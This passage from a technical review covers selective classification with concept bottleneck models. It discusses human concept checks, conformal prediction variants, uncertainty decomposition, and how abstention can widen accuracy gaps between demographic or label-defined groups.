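The measured accuracy is also uncertain. When the safeguard labels 44 flycatcher images at the 95% target, at most two are wrong. The calculation used in the threshold-setting algorithm above shows that two mistakes in 44 are compatible with a true error rate of up to 13.6% (with 95% confidence, for a single threshold fixed in advance). If the accuracy-target reading is right, the coverage figures also come from thresholds that meet the target on the test images. A clinic has to choose its threshold before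 it sees new patients, so it may get less coverage or miss the target.

The large melanoma gains are more convincing than any single flycatcher figure because they appear at every budget in the published results. At the 90% target, the plain bottleneck with random checks reached between 4.3% and 30.0% coverage, depending on the budget, while the safeguard with targeted checks reached between 38.6% and 82.9%.

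### Comparison with a network that has no concepts

Across the four photograph tasks and four accuracy targets (80, 85, 90 and 95%), the unassisted safeguard had higher coverage than the end-to-end network in six of 16 comparisons, lower in six and equal in four. The network did better on birds. At the 90% target it labelled every warbler image, so nobody would need to check concepts, and on flycatchers its coverage was more than twice the safeguard's. On melanoma the network didn't reach even 80% accuracy at any coverage, while the safeguard labelled 34.3% of the images at that target.

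Comparing the end-to-end network with the assisted safeguard is unfair to the network, because only the safeguard gets human help. A person could instead label the images the network abstains on, but Joren and colleagues don't compare the two uses of a person's time.

### Subtracting the cost of checks

Skirzyński and colleagues include the cost of checks in their measure. *Measuring What Matters*, the source of the robot task described above, also has an automation task in which models decide whether completed Sudoku boards are valid. A valid board has each digit from 1 to 9 exactly once in every row, column and 3 × 3 block. Each of the 27 concepts is present if a particular row, column or block satisfies this rule, and the label is "valid" only if all 27 are present.

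Each experiment uses 1,000 images of boards, half of them valid, with handwritten digits and small pencil marks in some cells. Skirzyński and colleagues used 600 boards for training, 200 for setting the abstention threshold and 200 for testing, and repeated everything ten times with new boards. They drew the boards at two resolutions: 50 pixels per cell, where the handwriting is legible, and 10 pixels, where it is hard to read. When a model abstains, a simulated person checks concepts one at a time and always answers correctly. The measure is:

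Work saved = coverage − average share of the concepts that a person checks per board

At 50 pixels with a 99% accuracy target, a standard concept bottleneck model labelled 79.8% of boards without help. With up to three checks on each remaining board, coverage rose to 84.0%. Subtracting 2.1 percentage points for the checks leaves 81.9% of the work saved. When a person could check every concept, coverage reached 88.5%, but the deduction for checks rose to 14 points and the work saved fell to 74.5%.

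The benchmark also tests three other kinds of concept model. Concept embedding models represent each concept with learned vectors instead of a single probability. The probabilistic models are those of Kim and colleagues. Energy-based models learn to detect concepts and predict the label together. The work saved at the 99% target was:

| Model | 50 pixels, no checks | Up to 3 | All | 10 pixels, no checks | Up to 3 | All |
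|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck | 79.8% | 81.9% | 74.5% | 58.8% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Concept embedding | 72.5% | 80.5% | 86.1% | 36.4% | 41.6% | 53.4% |
| Probabilistic | 79.5% | 80.3% | 80.5% | 39.6% | 40.5% | 26.5% |
| Energy-based | 53.1% | 67.1% | 58.0% | 34.5% | 54.0% | 43.4% |
| End-to-end network | 2.6% | – | – | 4.3% | – | – |

Many of these averages are imprecise, with standard errors of up to 15 percentage points. At 50 pixels, every concept model saved more work with up to three checks per board, but the gain was statistically significant only for the energy-based model and the probabilistic model, where it was less than one point. Only the concept embedding model saved significantly more work when a person could check everything.

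The best number of checks depends on how well the model detects concepts. For the standard bottleneck, it was three per deferred board at 50 pixels and eight at 10 pixels. A designer can find this number in advance, since choosing it on the boards reserved for setting the threshold reduced the work saved on the test boards by only about half a point. Compared with no checks, it increased the work saved by 3.1 points at 50 pixels and by 11.9 at 10 pixels, where the detectors were less accurate.

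Abstention matters less when the target is lower. At a 90% target and 50 pixels, every concept model saved at least 98% of the work without any checks. The 99% target is hard to verify with 200 boards, because even a model that labelled all 200 correctly could have a true error rate as high as 1.5% (with 95% confidence).

### Why some boards stay unresolved

At 50 pixels, the standard bottleneck would still defer 42% of the boards it deferred even if all 27 concepts were correct. The cause is its front-end model, a logistic regression that gives a board with exactly two broken rules an 89% probability of being valid, although invalid boards in this dataset break at least two rules. The concept embedding model gives such boards a 67% probability of being valid and would still defer only 12% of the boards it deferred.

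This problem is avoidable, because a person who has checked all 27 rules already knows whether the board is valid. If the designer wrote the rule for validity into the front-end model instead of having the model learn it, correct concept values would always give the correct label. Skirzyński and colleagues tested such a model for a different purpose, by giving some training boards the wrong label. With 30% of the labels wrong, the end-to-end network lost about 20 percentage points of accuracy, a learned front-end model lost about five, and the model with the built-in rule lost none.

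Small detection errors also add up over 27 concepts. The detectors got about 97.5% of concepts right at 50 pixels and about 92.3% at 10 pixels. If errors were independent, about half of the boards would have at least one wrong concept at 50 pixels, and 89% would at 10 pixels. The measured shares were 25% and 59%, so errors tend to occur on the same boards, probably because one misread digit can affect a row, a column and a block at once. The propagation formula leaves out this kind of dependence between concepts.

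The end-to-end network does well on birds but poorly on Sudoku, where the concept models have a built-in advantage. Their detectors pool the digits by row, column and block, so their design already contains the structure of the rules, which the end-to-end network has to learn from 600 boards. Skirzyński and colleagues expect the results to carry over to tasks such as document checking, where many conditions must all hold, but warn that the absolute savings may be smaller on real data.

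### When correct answers don't help

The robot task shows that checks can't make up for a missing concept. The robots have ten kinds of feet, and each robot's type depends partly on whether its feet are pointy or flat. Skirzyński and colleagues trained one bottleneck on the concept "pointy feet" and another on separate concepts for the six kinds of feet in the training data. In the test data, 40% of robots had one of the other four kinds, so none of the six concepts applied to them.

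| Concepts for feet | Accuracy without checks | All concepts corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Pointy or flat | 84.5% | 92.0% |
| Six specific kinds | 77.6% | 85.7% |

An end-to-end network reached 88% accuracy. Correct answers raised the first bottleneck's accuracy above that, but not the second's. With everything corrected, the second bottleneck correctly classified 92% of the robots with familiar feet and 77% of the others.

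Checking concepts can even reduce accuracy when software supplies the concept labels for training. In one test, the labels came from CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and correcting all the concepts reduced the bottleneck's accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%. To find out why, Skirzyński and colleagues rounded the model's own concept estimates to present or absent. Accuracy fell by a similar amount, although the rounding didn't change which concepts the model judged present. They conclude that the model had relied on leakage, which the rounding removed.

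A well-meant restriction on the front-end model can also remove most of the benefit of checks. Skirzyński and colleagues required the model never to count knees as evidence against one robot type, a restriction that was plausible but wrong. It made the bottleneck more accurate without checks, because the detector couldn't recognise knees anyway. But correcting every concept raised accuracy by only one or two points, compared with about eight without the restriction. A designer who compares the models only on their accuracy without checks would choose the restricted one, which benefits less from them.

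Skirzyński and colleagues also tested corrections on the skin-lesion collection that Joren and colleagues used, in which clinicians had labelled seven concepts. Correcting every concept raised accuracy from 69.0% to 83.8%, which left about one diagnosis in six wrong. The safeguard's results on melanoma suggest a similar limit, since its accuracy across all the test images stayed below 90% at every budget.

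## Other ways to abstain on concepts

When concepts are uncertain, a conceptual safeguard withholds the label and refers the concepts to a person. Other designs give the label but withhold the concepts, or give a set of possible answers instead of one. Some respond differently depending on the cause of the uncertainty.

### A label without an explanation

Lockhart, Magazzeni and Veloso (2022), in *Learn to explain yourself, when you can*, address datasets in which many examples lack concept labels. A detector trained on such data makes many mistakes, which an ordinary concept bottleneck model passes on to the label. Their "sidecar" model therefore trains the detector to predict the label as well, directly from the image. A switch then checks the highest concept probability:

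- If it is at least 0.75, the front-end model predicts the label from the concepts, and the user sees the concepts as an explanation.
- If it is lower, the user gets the detector's own label and no explanation.

Lockhart and colleagues tested the model on familiar image collections, using the original categories as concepts and a coarser distinction as the label. For CIFAR-10, the concepts are the ten categories, such as "cat" and "truck", and the label states whether the thing in the picture is alive. They removed a growing share of the concept labels from the training data:

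| Concept labels removed | Ordinary bottleneck, accuracy | Sidecar model, accuracy | Sidecar model, share of images explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.6% | 96.4% | 65.3% |
| 25% | 87.6% | 95.9% | 42.3% |
| 50% | 84.3% | 95.6% | 11.0% |
| 75% | 50.4% | 95.5% | 0.5% |

The bottom row shows little about the value of concepts, because the sidecar model bypasses them on 99.5% of the images. A network without any concepts reached 95.4%. In the top row, where all the concept labels were available, the sidecar model withheld about a third of its explanations. Those it gave had an F1 score of 0.91, compared with 0.73 for the ordinary bottleneck, which explained every image. The F1 score penalises both missed and falsely reported concepts.

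The ordinary bottleneck's 50.4% accuracy is worse than always answering "alive", which would be right for six of the ten categories. One would expect such low accuracy if training treated removed concept labels as "absent", because the detector would then learn to give a clear photograph of a cat only about a 25% probability of "cat". Training each concept's detector only on examples labelled for that concept, as Joren and colleagues suggest, would avoid this problem.

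The switch suits these datasets because each image has exactly one concept. A skin lesion can have several, and a single concept at 99% would then trigger an explanation even if all the others were at 50%. If every concept were clearly absent, the highest probability would be low and the switch would treat the lesion as uncertain. Lockhart and colleagues note that a designer can substitute another measure of uncertainty.

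If all concept probabilities for the lesion in the opening example are below 75%, the safeguard abstains and refers two concepts to an expert. The sidecar model instead outputs a diagnosis based directly on the photograph, so the expert has no concepts to correct. The safeguard also abstains on the earlier cats and dogs, which share both concepts. For these animals, the sidecar model's answer is no better than chance, but it still gives "fur" and "tail" as the explanation.

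### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a method that outputs a set of answers and limits how often the set omits the true one. The designer chooses an error rate α and a score for how badly an answer fits an input, such as one minus the probability that the model gives that answer. The method then works as follows:

1. Take n labelled cases that played no part in training, and compute the score of the true answer for each.
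2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest, and use the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the limit q.
3. For a new input, output every answer with a score of at most q.

With 99 labelled cases and α = 0.1, q is the 90th lowest score. *Towards Modeling Uncertainties of Self-explaining Neural Networks via Conformal Prediction* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard proof of the guarantee. The proof requires the labelled cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the cases is equally probable. The score of the new case's true answer is then equally likely to fall in any of 100 positions relative to the other 99 scores, so it has a 90% chance of being at most q. The proof doesn't require calibrated probabilities or even a good model, but a poor model tends to produce large sets.

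For a lesion with a 62% probability of melanoma, "melanoma" has a score of 0.38 and "not melanoma" a score of 0.62. If q is 0.5, the set contains only "melanoma". If q is 0.7, it contains both labels, which amounts to an abstention. If q is 0.3, the set is empty.

This guarantee is weaker for single labels, because it also counts sets with both labels, which can't be wrong. Suppose that of 1,000 lesions, 600 get both labels and 400 get one label, which is wrong for 100 of them. The true label is in 900 of the 1,000 sets, which meets the guarantee at α = 0.1, but the selective accuracy of the single labels is only 75%. A clinic that acts on single labels needs a guarantee about those labels, such as the one from the threshold-setting algorithm of Geifman and El-Yaniv. Both this guarantee and the conformal one are averages, so they can fail for a particular group.

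Researchers in this field use "coverage" for the share of sets that contain the true answer. The term "set accuracy" avoids confusion with the share of inputs that receive a prediction.

### Rejecting inputs that match no class

Zhang, Barry and Brandao (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability*, use conformal prediction to reject inputs that resemble no known class. Their front-end model learns a prototype for each class, which is a list of the concepts that a typical member has. To compare an input with a class, the model takes the difference between each concept's estimate and its value in the prototype, and adds up the differences. One of their examples has eight concepts:

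| Concept | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Estimate | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Difference | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The distance is 1.4, and concept 7 contributes the most to it. The conformal set contains every class whose distance is at most q. An input close to several prototypes gets several labels, and one far from all of them gets an empty set, which counts as a rejection. The size of the set therefore distinguishes ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones, whereas the selection gate of a safeguard uses only a label probability.

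Zhang and colleagues compared the prototypes with a logistic regression, aiming for a set accuracy of 95%:

| Data | Front-end model | Accuracy without abstention | Empty sets | Set accuracy | Labels per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, 200 species | Prototypes | 76.01% | 53.30% | 94.97% | 1 |
| Birds, 200 species | Logistic regression | 76.46% | 29.50% | 92.12% | 1 |
| Skin lesions, 5 diagnoses | Prototypes | 64.81% | 0% | 94.43% | 3.38 |
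| Skin lesions, 5 diagnoses | Logistic regression | 66.33% | 0% | 87.34% | 2.15 |
| Objects, 10 categories | Prototypes | 98.96% | 5.37% | 99.92% | 1 |
| Objects, 10 categories | Logistic regression | 99.17% | 5.07% | 99.96% | 1 |

The reported set accuracy for the birds must leave out the empty sets, since more than half of the prototype model's sets were empty and an empty set can't contain the right species. Over all bird photographs, the prototype model's sets contained the right species only 44% of the time (0.467 × 0.950), far below the guaranteed 95%. The same calculation for the objects gives about 95%.

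A failure of exchangeability could explain the bird result. Zhang and colleagues report much lower accuracy on the test photographs of birds than on the training photographs. If the photographs used to set q resembled the training data more closely than the test data, their distances would be too small, making q too strict. The prototype model was still useful as a selective classifier on the birds, with 46.7% coverage and 95.0% selective accuracy. On the skin lesions, it left an average of 3.4 of the five diagnoses open, so a dermatologist would learn little from it.

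The distance gives every concept the same weight. This made the model more robust than logistic regression when Zhang and colleagues randomly corrupted up to half of the concept estimates, but an error in a decisive concept counts no more than one in a trivial concept. They propose correcting the concepts with the largest differences first, but they measure these differences from the prototype of the true class. That helps a developer study known mistakes, but a clinic doesn't know the true class of a new case.

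### Sets of concepts and labels that agree

Conformal sets can also cover the concepts. Qian and colleagues first find how far the detector's estimates usually are from the true concepts, then include a label if some list of concept scores within that distance of the estimates would make the front-end model predict it. They tested this on CIFAR-100, with the 100 categories as concepts and 20 broader groups as labels. At α = 0.1, the set contained only the right label for 84.7% of images, compared with 80.5% for conformal prediction applied to the labels alone.

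Qian and colleagues assume only exchangeability for their guarantee on the labels, but the guarantee also requires the front-end model to give the right label when it receives the true concepts. A front-end model that always predicted "people" would put only "people" in every set, and most sets would be wrong.

*Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) makes this requirement explicit for models that derive the label from the concepts by fixed rules, such as the rules of addition. Its method, COCOCO, builds a conformal set of labels and a conformal set of concept combinations, then removes any member of either set that has no counterpart in the other.

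For example, suppose a model reads two handwritten digits and reports their sum. The first digit may be 1 or 7 and the second is 5, so the concept set contains (1, 5) and (7, 5). The label set contains 12 and 13. COCOCO removes (1, 5) because its sum, 6, isn't in the label set. It also removes 13 because neither combination adds to 13. This leaves (7, 5) and 12. Bortolotti and colleagues prove that one such round is always enough.

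The true answer survives if both original sets contained it and the rules are correct. If each set omits the truth at most 10% of the time, both contain it at least 80% of the time. The revised sets therefore have a weaker guarantee than the original ones. At a target of 90% for each original set, the results were:

| Task | Concept combinations per set, before and after | Concept set accuracy, before and after | Labels per set, after | Label set accuracy, after |
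|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 5.3 → 2.9 | 91% → 83% | 1.6 | 88% |
| Objects, incomplete rules | 6.3 → 5.9 | 92% → 84% | 1.2 | 89% |
| Restaurant reviews | 75.1 → 53.5 | 90% → 83% | 2.3 | 87% |
| Digits, no concept labels | 100 → 12.1 | 100% → 90% | 1.6 | 90% |

In the object data, the concepts can't distinguish dogs from horses or cars from trucks, which lowers the guarantee for the labels from 80% to 62%, though the measured figure was 89%. The model in the last row was trained only on sums, without labels for the individual digits. Its original concept sets contained all 100 pairs of digits, and the rules of addition eliminated most of them.

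To form a set of combinations, COCOCO builds a conformal set for each concept and divides the permitted error among these sets. The chance that at least one set fails is never more than the sum of the individual chances, even in a case like the dark patch. The guarantee therefore doesn't need the assumption that Bortolotti and colleagues use to justify this method, which is that the concepts are independent given the input.

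However, dividing the total error among the concepts requires many labelled cases. With 17 skin-lesion concepts and a total error of 10%, each concept can have an error rate of at most 0.59%, and the method needs at least 169 labelled cases before it can rule out any value of a concept. With the 112 bird concepts and the same total error, it needs at least 1,119.

A variant of COCOCO avoids this division and lets the user limit the size of the sets instead of the error rate. On the chest X-rays, Bortolotti and colleagues allowed at most two labels and five concept combinations. The sets contained the true label 91% of the time and the true combination 89% of the time, compared with expected guarantees of 82% and 77%. These limits are useful because a person can't realistically check 53 combinations for one restaurant review. Both versions need rules that link the concepts to the label, which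 a designer can write for arithmetic but perhaps not for melanoma.

### Separating ignorance from ambiguity

A concept probability of 50% can mean that the detector has seen too few similar examples, or that the input is unclear. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a restaurant review that reads "The waiter was efficient, I suppose." A model may be unsure about this review because it has rarely seen "I suppose", or because the sentence is ambivalent and people would disagree about it too. More training data can resolve the first kind of uncertainty (epistemic) but not the second (aleatoric).

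The CREDENCE system measures ignorance and ambiguity separately. It has five small concept detectors that share one language model, and it measures ignorance by the variance of their estimates. If the detectors give a concept probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the average is 0.5 and the variance is 0.1. If all five give 0.5, the average is the same but the variance is zero. A safeguard that received only the average would treat the two cases alike. CREDENCE measures ambiguity with a separate output trained on records of annotators' disagreement.

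CREDENCE splits each measure at its median, which gives four groups with different responses. On a dataset of restaurant reviews, the label predictions had the following accuracy:

| Ignorance | Ambiguity | Response | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Automate | 78.8% |
| High | Low | Collect training data | 56.6% |
| Low | High | Send to a person | 85.7% |
| High | High | Abstain | 65.3% |

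The predictions that go to a person are more accurate than those that the system automates. Mukherjee and colleagues send them to a person because people may legitimately disagree about such reviews, even when the model is usually right. A designer who wants accuracy would do better to accept predictions with low ignorance, whatever their ambiguity. Splitting at the median also makes the decision depend on the mix of reviews instead of an accuracy target. Half of the reviews count as uncertain on each measure, however good or bad the model is. Collecting training data may improve a later model, but the current review still needs a label.

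Mukherjee and colleagues tested the two measures with rank correlations, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect match in order. With the best language model for this purpose, the results were:

| Data | Ignorance and label errors | Ambiguity and annotator disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | 0.30 | 0.79 |
| Hate speech | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Emotions | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The best competing methods reached 0.20 and 0.36 on the restaurant reviews. Ignorance therefore predicts errors better than the alternatives, but still only modestly well. The high figure for ambiguity depends on training with records of disagreement, and it fell to 0.52 with a training method that doesn't use them.

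That high figure may also reflect missing information rather than disagreement. For the restaurant reviews, Mukherjee and colleagues measured how often annotators marked a concept as "unknown". They did so for 52% of all concept labels and about 75% of those for noise level. Readers may all agree that a review that never mentions noise leaves the noise level unknown.

CREDENCE could also help choose which concepts to check. Mukherjee and colleagues replaced five concept estimates per review with their true values, starting with those highest in either ambiguity or ignorance. On the restaurant reviews, accuracy rose by 18.7 percentage points when they ordered concepts by ambiguity and 6.4 when they ordered them by ignorance. This difference is hard to explain because that dataset has only four concepts, so correcting five as described would correct all of them in either order. On film reviews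 with 20 concepts, the gains were 19.1 and 2.1 points, respectively. For the film reviews, there were no disagreement records for training the ambiguity measure, and a language model supplied the concept labels.

Confirmation also makes the least sense for ambiguous concepts. If competent people disagree about whether a review praises the service, there may be no true value to confirm.

### Rejecting by discovered concepts

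All of these designs need a list of concepts in advance. *Conceptualizing Uncertainty* (Roberts, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) instead searches an existing classifier's inputs for visual patterns that are associated with its uncertainty. A person has to work out what each pattern represents by looking at examples. In one case, the classifier labelled a white wolf as a Samoyed, a white breed of dog. The patterns behind its prediction were a Samoyed's ears, face and legs, while those behind its uncertainty were a wolf's head, fur and legs.

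The method has four steps:

1. Measure how uncertain the classifier is about each image, using Monte Carlo dropout.
2. Divide the images into a certain and an uncertain group by fitting two overlapping bell curves to the uncertainty values.
3. Cut the images in each group into patches, and find a small number of patterns whose weighted sums approximately reproduce a neural network's internal description of the patches.
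4. Measure how much varying each pattern changes the estimated probability that an image belongs to the uncertain group.

Roberts and colleagues tried two rejection rules. The concept-only rule finds the strongest pattern in each image. It first rejects images whose strongest pattern is in the uncertain group, starting with those whose pattern is most important. The weighted rule combines the strongest pattern's group with the image's own uncertainty.

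They tested both rules in 20 runs of 1,000 images, 40% of which came from outside the classifier's known categories. Averaged over all rejection rates, the weighted rule gave significantly higher accuracy than rejecting the most uncertain images (p < 10⁻⁶). Above a rejection rate of about 20%, it also removed more of the images from unknown categories. The concept-only rule did better than uncertainty alone at medium rejection rates but worse at high ones, so the patterns are more useful as an addition to the uncertainty measure than as a replacement.

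The weighted rule gives an image's uncertainty a weight of +1 if its strongest pattern is from the uncertain group and −1 if it is from the certain group, then rejects the images with the highest values first. The description doesn't make clear whether to multiply the uncertainty by the weight or add the two. With multiplication, two images from the certain group with uncertainties of 0.05 and 0.60 get −0.05 and −0.60, so the rule rejects the more certain image first. Adding them instead gives −0.95 and −0.40, so the rule rejects the less certain image first, which is more sensible.

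The patterns can also help separate causes of uncertainty. Roberts and colleagues mixed blurred or otherwise distorted photographs with photographs of unfamiliar objects, and tried to remove only the distorted ones, since the others could be useful for retraining. Ranking the images by patterns that represent distortion scored 88.4 out of 100 on average, compared with 79.9 for ranking by total uncertainty. A small classifier trained to recognise distortion picked out the relevant patterns in place of a person, so the first ranking used information that the second did not have.

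A person can't give discovered patterns the kind of confirmation that a safeguard uses. Even if they recognise a pattern as a wolf's fur, the classifier has no front-end model to take that answer as input.

### Uncertain evidence for a model that always answers

As described earlier, Chatterjee and colleagues found that a language model used as the front-end model gives better answers when its input includes how certain each concept is. This also held for bird descriptions in which human annotators had marked each attribute as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely". Adding these words raised macro-F1 by 2.0 to 7.8 percentage points for language models that weren't given the photograph. Models that were given it gained at most 2.1 points, probably because they could check the attributes against the photograph.

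The models never abstained, but the certainty of the evidence helped predict whether their answers were right. That certainty didn't correlate with the models' own uncertainty about their answers, so an abstention rule based only on model confidence would miss a useful warning. A designer could have the system abstain when the evidence is uncertain, even if the model's confidence is high, and use labelled cases to set the threshold.

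### Choosing a design

A conceptual safeguard is most suitable when a wrong label would do serious harm and someone is available to check the concepts reliably. If every case needs an immediate answer and explanations are optional, the sidecar model fits better. It should have a separate rule for uncertain labels, because its switch tests only the concepts.

Conformal sets suit experts who can use a shortlist, such as a doctor deciding which diagnoses to rule out with further tests. COCOCO can shorten that list when reliable rules connect the concepts to the label. A guarantee of selective accuracy is more relevant for a system that acts on single labels without review.

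If unfamiliar inputs are the main concern, a designer can add a distance check like the prototype model's to a safeguard, so that a photograph unlike any known class goes straight to a person. A classifier without concept labels can use discovered patterns for a similar purpose. Measuring ignorance and ambiguity separately is worth the extra effort when developers can collect more data or when experts often disagree. A safeguard could use the ambiguity measure to decide which concepts need a second opinion before it accepts a confirmation.

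## How abstention can widen gaps between groups

As a selective classifier abstains more, it can become more accurate overall but less accurate for one group of people. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues showed this in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), using selective classifiers that don't use concepts. A conceptual safeguard also accepts or rejects each prediction based on the prediction's confidence, so it can have the same problem.

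### Five datasets with misleading clues

Jones and colleagues chose datasets with a spurious correlation, in which a feature often accompanies the label in the training data but doesn't determine it. For example, doctors often treat fluid around the lungs with a chest tube, so a classifier of chest X-rays can learn to look for the tube. It then does badly on patients who have the fluid but no tube, and doctors may not have diagnosed or treated these patients yet.

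In each dataset, every combination of label and clue forms a group. The classifiers never receive the group as an input.

| Dataset | Question | Misleading clue | Usual worst group | Its accuracy as abstentions increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Is this person blond? | Gender | Blond men | Falls |
| Waterbirds | Is this a waterbird or a landbird? | Water or land in the background | Waterbirds on land | Mixed |
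| CheXpert-device | Is there fluid around the lungs? | A chest tube or other support device | Patients with fluid but no device | Mixed |
| CivilComments | Is this comment toxic? | Mention of a Christian identity | Toxic comments with such a mention | Mixed |
| MultiNLI | Does one sentence imply another, contradict it or neither? | Words such as "never" | "Neither" pairs with such words | Rises slowly |

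Overall accuracy rose on all five datasets as the classifiers abstained more. On CelebA, however, the classifier's high-confidence predictions about blond men were wrong more often than its low-confidence ones, so abstaining on the low-confidence ones lowered accuracy for that group. Blond men make up only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs.

On MultiNLI, abstention helped the worst group less than it helped the others. When overall coverage fell from 100% to 50%, the worst group's accuracy rose from 65% to 75%, while the next group's rose from 77% to 95%. The worst group's error rate fell by less than a third, and the next group's fell by more than three quarters.

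These results use the network's largest output probability as the confidence score. When Jones and colleagues repeated the tests with Monte Carlo dropout, the pattern was similar, though slightly worse for some of the worst-performing groups.

### How abstention can lower a group's accuracy

To explain the pattern, Jones and colleagues use the margin, which is the classifier's confidence with a plus sign if the prediction is right and a minus sign if it is wrong. For two labels, they define confidence as

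½ · ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the predicted label.

The margin is 0 when p is 50% and 1 when p is 88%. With a confidence threshold t, the classifier predicts correctly when the margin is at least t, predicts incorrectly when it is −t or less, and abstains in between. A threshold of t = 1 corresponds to a selection gate with τ = 0.12.

Suppose two groups have 1,000 cases each, and their margins follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. The mean is 1 in group A and −0.25 in group B.

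| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Right and wrong without abstention | 841 and 159 | 401 and 599 |
| Accuracy without abstention | 84% | 40% |
| Right and wrong at t = 1 | 500 and 23 | 106 and 227 |
| Coverage at t = 1 | 52% | 33% |
| Accuracy at t = 1 | 96% | 32% |

Overall accuracy rises from 62% to 71%, so someone who looked only at the total would conclude that abstention works well.

Abstaining at a low threshold raises accuracy in group A and lowers it in group B. Predictions with confidence near zero are right about as often as they are wrong, so a low threshold removes roughly equal numbers of each. Removing 30 right and 30 wrong predictions from group A raises its accuracy from 84% to 86%, because the group loses 30 of its 159 mistakes but a much smaller share of its correct predictions. The same removal lowers group B's accuracy slightly, because most of its predictions are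 wrong and it therefore loses a larger share of its correct ones.

Jones and colleagues prove a general version of this for margins whose distribution is symmetric about its mean and "left-log-concave". Left-log-concave means that the logarithm of F(m), the share of margins at or below m, is concave everywhere below the mean. Normal and uniform distributions satisfy both conditions, and so does an equal mixture of two normal distributions with the same spread. For a group whose margins satisfy both conditions, a higher threshold never lowers accuracy if full-coverage accuracy is at least 50%, and never raises it if full-coverage accuracy is below 50%.

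Some asymmetric distributions behave in the same way. If accuracy rises with the threshold for a symmetric distribution, it still rises when the distribution is skewed towards correct predictions, and if it falls, it still falls when the distribution is skewed towards wrong ones. On Waterbirds and CheXpert-device, the classifier was right more than half of the time on the worst group, but the group's margins were skewed towards confident mistakes. The theorem doesn't cover this combination, and accuracy in these groups first rose and then fell as coverage decreased.

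Selective accuracy can fall even when the classifier makes fewer mistakes. In group B, wrong predictions drop from 599 to 227. The danger is that people trust the remaining predictions more because the classifier didn't abstain on them, although they are now less reliable.

### Calibration and groups defined by the label

If the classifier's confidence were calibrated in group B, at least 88% of its predictions there at t = 1 would be right. Only 32% are, so it is badly overconfident in that group. Calibration within a group, such as all patients with dark skin, rules out such low accuracy. It also keeps accuracy from falling as the threshold rises, because the accuracy of the accepted predictions then equals their average confidence.

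However, Jones and colleagues also define their groups by the true label. The accuracy for blond men is the share of them whom the classifier identifies as blond, and this kind of accuracy can fall even if the classifier is perfectly calibrated.

In the screening example from the discussion of the accuracy guarantee, the gate accepted 1,000 lesions, 68 of them melanomas, and the classifier found 19 of the melanomas. Suppose the programme also has 200 lesions with a 60% probability of melanoma, on which the gate abstains. Without abstention, the classifier would label all 200 "melanoma", correctly for 120 of them, so it would find 139 of 188 melanomas, or 74%. With abstention, it finds 19 of the 68 among the accepted lesions, or 28%. The classifier misses 49 melanomas either way, but with abstention a person has to find the other 120.

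### The group-agnostic reference

To judge how much a group should gain from abstention, Jones and colleagues also construct a group-agnostic reference. At each threshold, it has the same numbers of right and wrong predictions as the real classifier, but they are drawn at random from all groups. It shows what would happen if abstention removed the same share of correct predictions from every group, and the same share of mistakes. It can't be used as a real classifier, because constructing it requires knowing which predictions are right.

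In the example, the real classifier keeps 49% of all correct predictions and 33% of all mistakes at t = 1. Applying these shares to group B gives 196 right and 197 wrong predictions. The reference is therefore 50% accurate in group B, compared with 32% for the real classifier.

On the five datasets, the real classifiers generally did substantially worse than this reference on the worst group. They were much further behind a second, best-case reference, which takes correct predictions from the worst group first and mistakes from the best group first.

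Matching the group-agnostic reference is hard because the first abstentions must remove at least as large a share of the worst group's mistakes as of everyone else's. Jones and colleagues express this as a necessary condition for groups with accuracies between 50% and 100%:

f_others(0) / f_worst(0) ≤ error rate of the others / error rate of the worst group

Here f(0) is the density of margins at zero, which measures how common very hesitant predictions are. If the worst group has four times the error rate of the others, it needs at least four times their density of very hesitant predictions to meet the condition. The condition is harder to meet when the accuracy gap at full coverage is larger.

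Suppose group C has normal margins with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, so its full-coverage accuracy is 69%. Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.1 removes 14% of group A's mistakes but only 11% of group C's. At t = 1, group C's accuracy is 82%, below the reference of 86% for two groups of equal size. The gap between A and C still narrows from 15 percentage points to 13, so a group can fall short of the reference without the gap in points widening. The relative gap does widen, because C's error rate goes from about twice A's to four times A's.

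Groups A and C are an example of a more general result. If the two margin distributions are log-concave and differ only in position, the worse group can't beat the reference at any threshold. Jones and colleagues simulated pairs of normal distributions with different means and spreads, and the worse group underperformed the reference in most cases. It could beat the reference mainly when its margins were less spread out than the other group's.

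That exception can replace an accuracy gap with a coverage gap. Suppose group D has a mean margin of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.4, so its full-coverage accuracy is 77%. At t = 1, its accuracy is 99%, higher than both the reference (95%) and group A (96%). But the classifier labels only 4% of group D, compared with 52% of group A, because it is rarely confident about anyone in group D.

### Training for the worst group

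Since large gaps at full coverage make the problem worse, Jones and colleagues tried to remove them before adding abstention. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples, so a small group hardly affects it. They used group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which minimises the average loss of whichever group currently has the highest:

L = max over groups g of (average loss in g)

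The resulting models had much smaller accuracy gaps at full coverage. As they abstained more, the worst group's accuracy rose on all five datasets. The rate of increase was close to the reference, although small shortfalls remained on Waterbirds and CheXpert-device. The method also made the groups' margin distributions more alike, even though it targets only the average loss in each group.

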